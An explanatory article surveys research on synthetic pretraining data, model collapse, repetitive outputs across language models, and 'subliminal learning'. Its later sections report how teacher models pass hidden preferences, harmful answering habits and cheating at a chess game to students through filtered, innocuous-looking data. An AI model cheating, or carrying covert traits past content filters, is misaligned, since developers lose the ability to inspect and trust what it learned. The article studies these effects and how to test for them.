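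In most of the tests, using a generator with more than 1 billion parameters gave no further benefit. For mathematics problems, the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 led to a score of 15.31 and the 27-billion-parameter version to 14.76. However, a prompt that asked the generator to plan before rewriting worked better with 4 billion parameters, and the largest student gained slightly from a 12-billion-parameter generator.

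Variety in the generated text mattered more than following the prompt strictly. Student models trained on SmolLM2's text did better than those trained on Qwen 3's. In a sample of 1,000 mathematics problems from each generator, Qwen 3 always included a problem and a solution, while SmolLM2 gave a complete solution only 68% of the time. But 115 of the Qwen 3 texts began with identical wording, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. SmolLM2 had also been trained to rewrite text, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

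The team used SmolLM2 to produce FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion tokens, in about 14,700 GPU-hours. They estimate that an earlier project with a 70-billion-parameter generator used 24 times as much computation to produce fewer tokens. Rephrasing also makes low-quality web pages more useful. When rephrased low-quality pages replaced half of a high-quality dataset, the score rose from 11.82 to 12.99.

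DatologyAI reports larger gains from its own method, BeyondWeb, in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025). The company sells data curation, and BeyondWeb is part of its product. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 40% BeyondWeb text and 60% web text needed 23.2 billion tokens to match the accuracy that web text alone gave after 180 billion, a 7.7-fold speedup. After 180 billion tokens, it averaged 63.7% on 14 benchmarks, compared with 56.6% for web text and 61.1% for the best competing synthetic dataset.

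The 7.7-fold figure does not isolate the effect of rephrasing, because the BeyondWeb text came from carefully selected pages and the web dataset had received little filtering. The advantage over the best competing dataset, which also drew on high-quality pages, is a fairer measure. In a separate test, accuracy was 49.2% with rephrased high-quality pages and 48.6% with rephrased ordinary pages, so better sources helped only slightly.

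In these studies, rephrasing did not require a very large generator, but the size beyond which a larger one stopped helping varied. Hugging Face found little benefit above 1 billion parameters, and DatologyAI found little above 3 billion. Meta found that 8 billion worked better than 3 billion, but 70 billion worked no better than 8 billion. The best mixture also varied. Hugging Face's scores peaked when 60% to 80% of the text was synthetic, about twice the share that Meta recommends. The studies used different formats, web datasets and measures, so a developer cannot simply adopt either share.

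### What separates rephrasing from invention

Each rephrased document can add rare facts to the data, because the generator works from a source it did not write. Suppose a shop's web page says that customers can return anything within 30 days except swimwear. A model that turns the page into questions and answers can include the swimwear rule even if no such rule appeared in its training data. A model that writes a textbook chapter from the keyword "refunds" will probably mention a 30-day limit, because many shops have one, and leave out the exception.

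This helps explain why rephrasing avoids the decline that Nakamura and colleagues saw when OLMo-2 models trained on their own continuations. But the distinction is one of degree, because a careless rephrasing can drop the swimwear rule or add one the shop does not have, and a model writing a textbook with access to reference works can include facts it did not know.

Invented text can also be useful. DatologyAI's team compared simple summaries of web pages with Cosmopedia, a set of textbooks, blog posts and stories that a larger model had generated from topic prompts. Models trained on the two reached nearly the same accuracy, about 47%, compared with 45.5% for a model trained on the same web pages twice. The team suggests that both methods pack more information into each token. But like distillation, invented text mostly passes on information the larger model already contains.

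Rephrasing is limited because 10 versions of one page contain roughly the same facts as the original. Some apparent exceptions come from the generator's knowledge. DatologyAI had a model write continuations for the first half of each web paragraph. Training on these halves and continuations matched training on twice as much real text. But the generator had already been trained on far more text than the experiment provided to the model being trained, so the result does not show that a model can double a dataset by itself.

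Developers now use rephrasing on a large scale. According to *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Nvidia's Nemotron-CC project rephrased two trillion tokens, and the technical reports of Microsoft's Phi-4, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and other recent models describe hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens in pretraining. DatologyAI's team adds Kimi K2, Grok and GPT-5 to the models whose developers report using or benefiting from rephrased text. Amounts vary by company, from none in MAI-Thinking-1 to 13% of the pretraining data in Laguna XS.2.

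### When models learn from one another

Most research on collapse follows one model and its successors, but text on the web comes from many models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network, with an arrow from each source of data to every model that learns from it. A source is stable if it never learns from anything else in the network. Real data is stable, and so is a model whose weights no longer change.

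They define collapse as an error that becomes infinitely larger, over endless rounds, than that of a model trained on the same amount of real data. Two rules determine which models collapse:

1. A model collapses if no chain of arrows leads to it from a stable source.
2. A model also collapses if it learns, directly or through others, from a model that collapses under the first rule.

Suppose models B, C and D train only on one another's output. Without outside information, their random errors build up and all three collapse. Model A trains on real data and on text from D. It collapses too, even if 90% of its data is real, because the errors in the other 10% grow without limit. If B starts training on some real data, none of the four models collapses, because information from that data reaches C and D through B's output.

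A model can therefore avoid collapse without training directly on real data, as long as its sources are connected to some. A small change in which model learns from which can also cause collapse. If a model with fixed weights teaches a second model, neither collapses. But if the first model then starts to learn only from the second, they form a closed loop, and every model that learns from them will eventually collapse.

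The proofs cover regression and a broad class of similar statistical methods, and Wu and colleagues also ran experiments on small images. The proofs assume that each source keeps supplying at least a fixed share of a model's data and that datasets do not grow too quickly. The result is about what happens over infinitely many rounds, so it does not predict how soon model A would be noticeably damaged. Avoiding collapse also does not make a model accurate, since a model with fixed weights can keep supplying the same mistakes.

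Large models trained on the web all have some connection to human writing, so the first rule is unlikely to apply to them. It matters more for specialised models that exchange synthetic data because real records are private, as in medicine. A hospital that buys synthetic patient records cannot tell from the records alone whether their source still has access to real patient data.

### How likely collapse is for future models

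Schaeffer and colleagues argue that catastrophic collapse is unlikely because developers keep existing internet data between training runs, their datasets are growing, and their filters are improving. Major laboratories also have large collections of text from before AI writing became common. Under those conditions, Schaeffer and colleagues expect that average error will not rise catastrophically or grow without limit, though they do expect some rare data to be lost.

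In *Strong Model Collapse*, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues argue that mixing in real data does not generally prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. They support this with theory and an experiment in which as little as 1% synthetic text harmed a small language model. Schaeffer and colleagues quote the paper as the opposing position.

The two sides make different assumptions about the errors in synthetic data. The regression result for accumulation assumes random errors, which partly cancel out. As Barzilai and Shamir explain, *Strong Model Collapse* instead considers a single round in which some of the data comes from a source that differs from reality in a fixed way, so more data from that source reinforces the same error.

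Adding a fixed error to the accumulation example shows how much this matters. Suppose every synthetic dataset shifts the estimate in the same direction by an amount b, in addition to the random noise. The new dataset still makes up 1/n of the total in round n, so the shifts add up to

b × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

The drift is about 4.2b after 100 rounds and has no upper limit. Keeping the old data slows it but does not stop it. Language models plausibly make consistent errors of this kind, since they share habits of style and may share factual mistakes. The π²/6 limit is therefore too optimistic for them unless filtering or new real data corrects the errors.

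In pretraining experiments by Meta, Hugging Face and DatologyAI, adding rephrased text to web text produced much better models than web text alone, which contradicts the strongest version of the pessimistic view. But the models had at most 8 billion parameters, most were trained on far less text than commercial models, and every experiment involved only one round. The experiments therefore don't show what happens when several generations of models train on web data that includes text generated by earlier generations.

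Schaeffer and colleagues note that some of the guarantees for accumulation hold only if models do not produce text at an ever faster rate. They cite an estimate from early 2024 that ChatGPT wrote about a thousandth as many words each day as all of humanity. Its use has grown much since then. They also acknowledge the precautionary argument that if people are wrong to dismiss the risk of collapse, low-quality text could flood the web and prevent further progress.

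While the dispute continues, developers can keep dated copies of human text, record where synthetic data comes from and check models on rare cases. Checks on rare cases are easy to neglect because average loss, the main measure in this debate, barely changes when a model forgets something that few documents mention. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that people who already appear least often in the data may be the most affected.

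## Loss of variety and inherited traits in a single round

Model collapse takes many rounds, but a single round of training on one teacher's output can change a student in ways the developer did not intend. The teacher may repeat a few phrases and ideas, so the student learns a narrow range of answers. It may also pass on a preference that nobody could find by reading the data. Either effect can occur without the other, so a varied dataset can still carry a hidden preference.

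### Measuring variety

The simplest measure of variety is the share of phrases, such as four-word sequences, that appear only once in a dataset. It detects copied wording but not an idea repeated in new words. Nonsense also scores high, as the strings of brackets and punctuation did in Liu and Han's experiment.

A second measure uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if the texts are unrelated. It can detect paraphrases, but it is also higher for answers that share a topic, format or style. In addition, a dataset of many near-copies and a few very different answers can have the same average similarity as a set of mild variations.

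A third approach is to label the main idea of each answer and calculate the effective number of ideas, exp(−Σ p log p), where p is each idea's share of the answers. If half the metaphors for time compare it to a river and half to a thief, the result is 2. If 80% use a river, 10% a thief and 10% a candle, the result is 1.9. Because such different datasets can get nearly the same result, the share of the most common idea is needed too. The result also depends on whether the labeller treats "stream" and "river" as one idea.

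### Similar answers within and across models

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. They chose 100 and sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they discuss in detail. The average cosine similarity between one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2.

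Different models also gave similar answers, and the average similarity between pairs of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a product description. For each request, the researchers found the 50 most similar answers among all 1,250. On average, those 50 came from about eight models, whereas they would have come from one if the models had nothing in common.

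Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the study in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using 15 mostly newer models and 12 topics for metaphors. The average similarity within a model was 0.805, so the original measurement holds up. But they argue that unrelated requests give too low a baseline, because any two sensible answers to the same request will be fairly similar. In the original data, pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with at least 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request. The models do repeat ideas, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request.

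They also dispute the best-known example in the original study, in which metaphors about time formed two groups, rivers and weavers. A language model labelled the metaphors in the new answers, and 80.5% used a river and 13.6% a weaver. In answers from 43 of the original models, the figures were 90.2% and 3.3%. The answers were more lopsided than two groups would suggest, although they included many rare alternatives. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics.

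Neither study compares models with people, so the evidence shows that models repeat themselves and one another, but not that they do so more than people would. A river is an old metaphor for time, and people might choose it as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts but suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions.

### Why answers converge

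Preference training is one likely cause of the loss of variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes earlier evidence that annotators tend to favour answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward model that learned those preferences perfectly would still give typical text higher scores, and collecting more preferences of the same kind would not help.

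Reinforcement learning can turn a slight bias into a large one. If a penalty of weight β discourages the model from moving away from its original behaviour, the ideal result of training is

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward/β)

Suppose a model begins half its replies with "Hello" and half with "Hi", and the reward model scores "Hi" 0.1 higher because it sounds more familiar. With β = 0.05, the odds of "Hi" rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and its share goes from 50% to 88%. Without the penalty, the share would approach 100%.

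Jiang and colleagues looked for such unjustified differences in reward by having 25 people rate each of 750 answers. The scores from reward models and judges correlated less well with the average human rating when the answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them. Some of this drop is expected, because a correlation usually shrinks when the answers differ less in quality. Still, if people consider two answers equally good but the reward model scores one higher, training will favour that answer for no good reason.

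According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, supervised fine-tuning can leave a model either less or more varied than its target, depending on the model and the dataset.

Developers add to the problem when they send one prompt thousands of times, because the answers then differ only through random sampling, and the most probable ones recur. Different companies' models could be similar because they share data sources or were trained on one another's output. Jiang and colleagues suggest both explanations but did not test them.

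### Remedies and their costs

The most direct way to add variety is to put a different real document in each prompt, as developers do when they rephrase web pages, but the dataset also picks up the documents' errors. Personas require fewer resources and vary the tone and situation, but if the teacher model generates the characters, they will reflect how it tends to portray people.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of their prompt. One of the most effective told the model it was a poet known for startling images. For one model, this prompt raised the estimated number of independent directions of variation in the answers' embeddings from 17.4 to 28.9. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers that could be labelled fell from 48% to about 34%. However, the share of answers with no clear idea rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%, and the effective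 number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, an increase that was not statistically significant. The researchers did not measure quality, so the prompts may have produced stranger answers rather than more ideas.

Using several teachers also helps less than one might expect, because different models' most common answers are often the same. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, studied models that each start with some private real data and then train on a shared pool of generated text. In their theory and experiments, models learned about things missing from their own data but also became more alike on shared tasks. For example, if one shop's model is trained on rules for furniture returns and another's on rules for swimwear returns, each can learn the other's rules, but both may also end up explaining them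 in the same way.

Verbalized sampling means prompting a model for several answers and a probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of requesting five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, then sampling one according to those probabilities. The aim is to recover answers that the model can produce but rarely does when it writes one at a time.

In verbalized sampling, asking for a list of answers may matter more than asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original verbalized sampling prompt with one that simply asked for all the answers. The table shows the percentage of possible answers that each prompt covered in up to 100 attempts on simple questions with many answers.

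| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for all the answers | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Original verbalized sampling prompt | 89.3% | 77.6% |

When a model writes its answers as a list, the earlier answers are in its context and it can avoid repeating them, which may account for much of the benefit. The test measures coverage. It doesn't check whether the stated probabilities match how often people would give each answer, and nothing guarantees that they do. Answers near the end of a long list may also be poor.

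Developers can also reward variety during training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one method that keeps high-quality rare answers and another that rewards novelty and surprise along with usefulness. The quality requirement is essential because a model rewarded only for unusual phrases could fill its answers with odd words. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also warns that too much diversity produces random, unhelpful answers.

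When a developer has enough real examples, ordinary fine-tuning on them may be the better choice, since it can correct both too little variety and too much. The developer also needs real data to know how much variety to aim for, such as whether the right share of "Hello" is 50% or 90%.

### When sameness matters

Less variety is harmless when there is one right answer and the student needs only that answer, as when 1,000 copies of a refund calculation all end in $38. The questions still need to vary, and a student trained on only one solution method may have no alternative when that method fails.

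A lack of variety in training data does more harm when unusual cases occur in real use and need different treatment. Suppose 2% of a shop's customers write in a regional dialect, but the teacher never uses it in the training conversations it writes. A student that misunderstands all of these customers loses at most 2 percentage points on an overall test, and loses nothing if the same teacher wrote the test. The same applies to customers who want to return a gift but have no order number.

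Minority views can disappear in a similar way, because a model that always gives the majority's answer will please most raters every time. Developers therefore need separate results for each group or type of case, preferably on real examples.

### A preference hidden in numbers

A dataset can also pass on something that is not visible in it at all. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they named subliminal learning, in 2025, and *Nature* published a later version of their paper in 2026. In Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, the procedure has four steps:

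1. The researchers give a teacher model a hidden instruction to love an animal, such as owls or cats.
2. They ask it to continue short lists of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, it might write 654, 823, 571 and so on.
3. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. A student that starts from the same model trains on the remaining lists, without the hidden instruction. The researchers then ask it in 50 different ways to name its favourite animal.

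The size of the effect depends greatly on how the student is trained. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student named cats 3% of the time when training could change all its weights. Another was trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to them. It named cats 87% of the time with the smallest possible addition, rank 1.

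These are best-case figures, because the researchers chose the learning rate that produced the strongest preference in each setting. They also excluded students that no longer produced sensible text. Other experiments include control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. These controls rule out training on numbers alone as the cause of the preference for cats.

Cloud and colleagues also shuffled the numbers across the teacher's answers, which kept the same numbers but destroyed their order and their connection to the prompts. The effect fell sharply, so the signal was mostly in how the numbers were arranged, not in a few numbers associated with owls.

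### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a student that starts with the teacher's original weights moves towards the teacher when it trains on the teacher's outputs, whatever those outputs are about. The main idea is easiest to see with a squared-error penalty. Let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its preference, and let the matrix J record how the outputs on the number prompts respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. One training step changes the student's weights in the direction JᵀJd, and the overlap between this step and d is

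dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|²

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves towards the teacher if their outputs on the number prompts differ at all. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the overlap could be positive, negative or zero.

The theorem covers one small step near the shared starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the theorem does not guarantee the same direction over many steps. The theorem also applies to a teacher whose weights have changed, but in many experiments the teacher only receives an instruction.

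Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose an explanation for those experiments. They found that an instruction to love cats shifts the model's internal activity in a roughly constant direction, called a steering vector. The shift slightly changes which numbers the model writes. A student model can imitate those numbers by learning the same shift, which also makes it favour cats when it is later asked about animals.

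To test this, Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, and nearly all the effect disappeared. Reversing the learned shift in the student removed more than half of the effect. Across 16 animals, students mostly acquired the same preferences that the researchers could produce by adding the shift directly. For four animals, adding the shift never produced the preference, and students did not acquire it either.

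Simon Schrodi and colleagues looked for the signal in the text and traced it to a small number of positions where teachers with different preferences would have written different tokens. This is compatible with the steering account, which describes what the student learns from the signal.

The student often inherits the teacher's traits only crudely. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that the student mostly picks up the concept, such as cats, largely regardless of whether the teacher loves or hates it. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher's preference for one colour also raised the student's preference for similar colours. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that a teacher instructed to hold a simple preference passed it on in only one of four models tested, and that a more complex opinion did not transfer.

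### How fragile the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that subliminal learning depends on training with LoRA. The effect was strongest at middle LoRA ranks and disappeared when all the weights could change. But they used one learning rate for every rank. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the effect was strongest at the lowest ranks. With 500,000 different number lists, it was also strong when all the weights could change.

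Feng and colleagues suggest that adopting a hidden preference is a simple change that lets a student model fit many examples at once. A student with plenty of freedom can memorise a small dataset instead, but the simple change becomes more likely when the student is restricted or the dataset is larger. Limiting how far a student can move from its original weights can therefore make it more likely to adopt the preference, even though the limit seems like a precaution.

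Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, with Qwen's standard instructions in every prompt. At one LoRA rank, the student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when those instructions were present and 12.9% when they were absent. The original model's rate was 8.9%. A test whose instructions differ from those used in training could therefore miss most of the preference.

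### Transfer between different models

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the preference for owls did not pass between different base models, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) looked for weaker effects in small models whose history they knew. They trained many students on number lists and counted those with a stronger preference than every control student. The table shows how common these students were and how far their probability of naming the animal exceeded a matched control's.

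| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

All these results are statistically significant, so the effect does not require a shared starting point, but it is usually far weaker without one. Many of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models came after long training that damaged the student's general ability.

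Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's lists with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. These lists retained 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo. This differs from the shuffling result in larger models. It may help explain how some preferences transfer between models, since number frequencies do not depend on shared weights.

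Preferences pass between models more easily through ordinary prose. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher model with a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answers everyday questions, and a filter removes every answer that seems to reveal the preference. Students from other model families can still acquire it from the remaining answers. But Feng and colleagues describe later work that found subtle traces of the preference in those answers, which people and model judges could often identify, so the transfer may be due to an ordinary failure of filtering.

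### Harmful and useful traits

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested whether harmful behaviour can pass through harmless data. They trained a teacher model to give bad answers in one narrow area, then used it to train a student model, built from the same original model, on benign prompts. In one method, the student imitated the teacher's answers after a filter removed harmful ones. In another, the student wrote its own answers and the teacher supplied only the probability of each token. The table shows how often a student based on Llama 3.1 8B gave coherent but harmful, false or unhelpful answers. The original model did so 6.7% of the time and the teacher 83.3%.

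| Training prompts | Student imitates the teacher | Teacher scores the student's text |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 57.6% | 67.2% |
| Mathematics problems | 25.6% | 24.5% |

Answers to the everyday requests can more easily contain slightly bad advice that the filter might miss, so some of that larger effect may come from visible content. This explanation is less likely for the mathematics results, because the rate was still 21.8% when the teacher supplied only its probabilities for the dataset's own correct solutions. In another experiment, the researchers filtered harmful answers out of the student's own writing before each update, and the behaviour spread just as much.

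When an aligned teacher trained students that had learned to misbehave, their behaviour returned close to that of the original model under every training method tested. Harmful behaviour had passed from teacher to student only partly. This difference may be due to the extensive safety training the original models had already received.

A student model can also inherit skills from its teacher. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters, then had it answer unrelated questions and removed anything about counting or spelling. Training a student on 11,000 of those answers raised its counting score from 27.3% to 44.1%, and a student with only its attention layers trained reached 59.8%. A control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%.

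Students trained on number lists from a teacher that cheated at a computer chess game tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model, though they had learned from the teacher's probabilities as well as its text. The same mechanism could partly explain why training on conversations written to shape a model's character works, if the teacher and student share a base model.

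### What a content filter can miss

Filtering data by its content can remove harmful advice, animal names and obvious hints, but it does not reliably remove a trait carried by small differences in which numbers or words the teacher chose. Paraphrasing the data is not reliable either. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that paraphrasing destroys the signal, while Askin and colleagues cite other experiments in which traits survived it.

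Removing all of the teacher's text may not stop a student from inheriting the teacher's traits. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student picked up a judge's preference from the judge's scores alone. The researchers did not detect the effect when they built the judge on a different model. Preference leakage is a different problem, in which a judge favours students trained on its data, but both are easier to avoid when the models come from different families.

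Developers often have good reasons to use related models, such as having one generation of a model family write data for the next. They need to test the teacher for unwanted behaviour before it generates data, then compare the student with a control trained on the same prompts but with a different teacher's answers. The comparison has to use the training settings and instructions planned for the final model, because data that looks safe under one set-up can pass on a strong preference under another.
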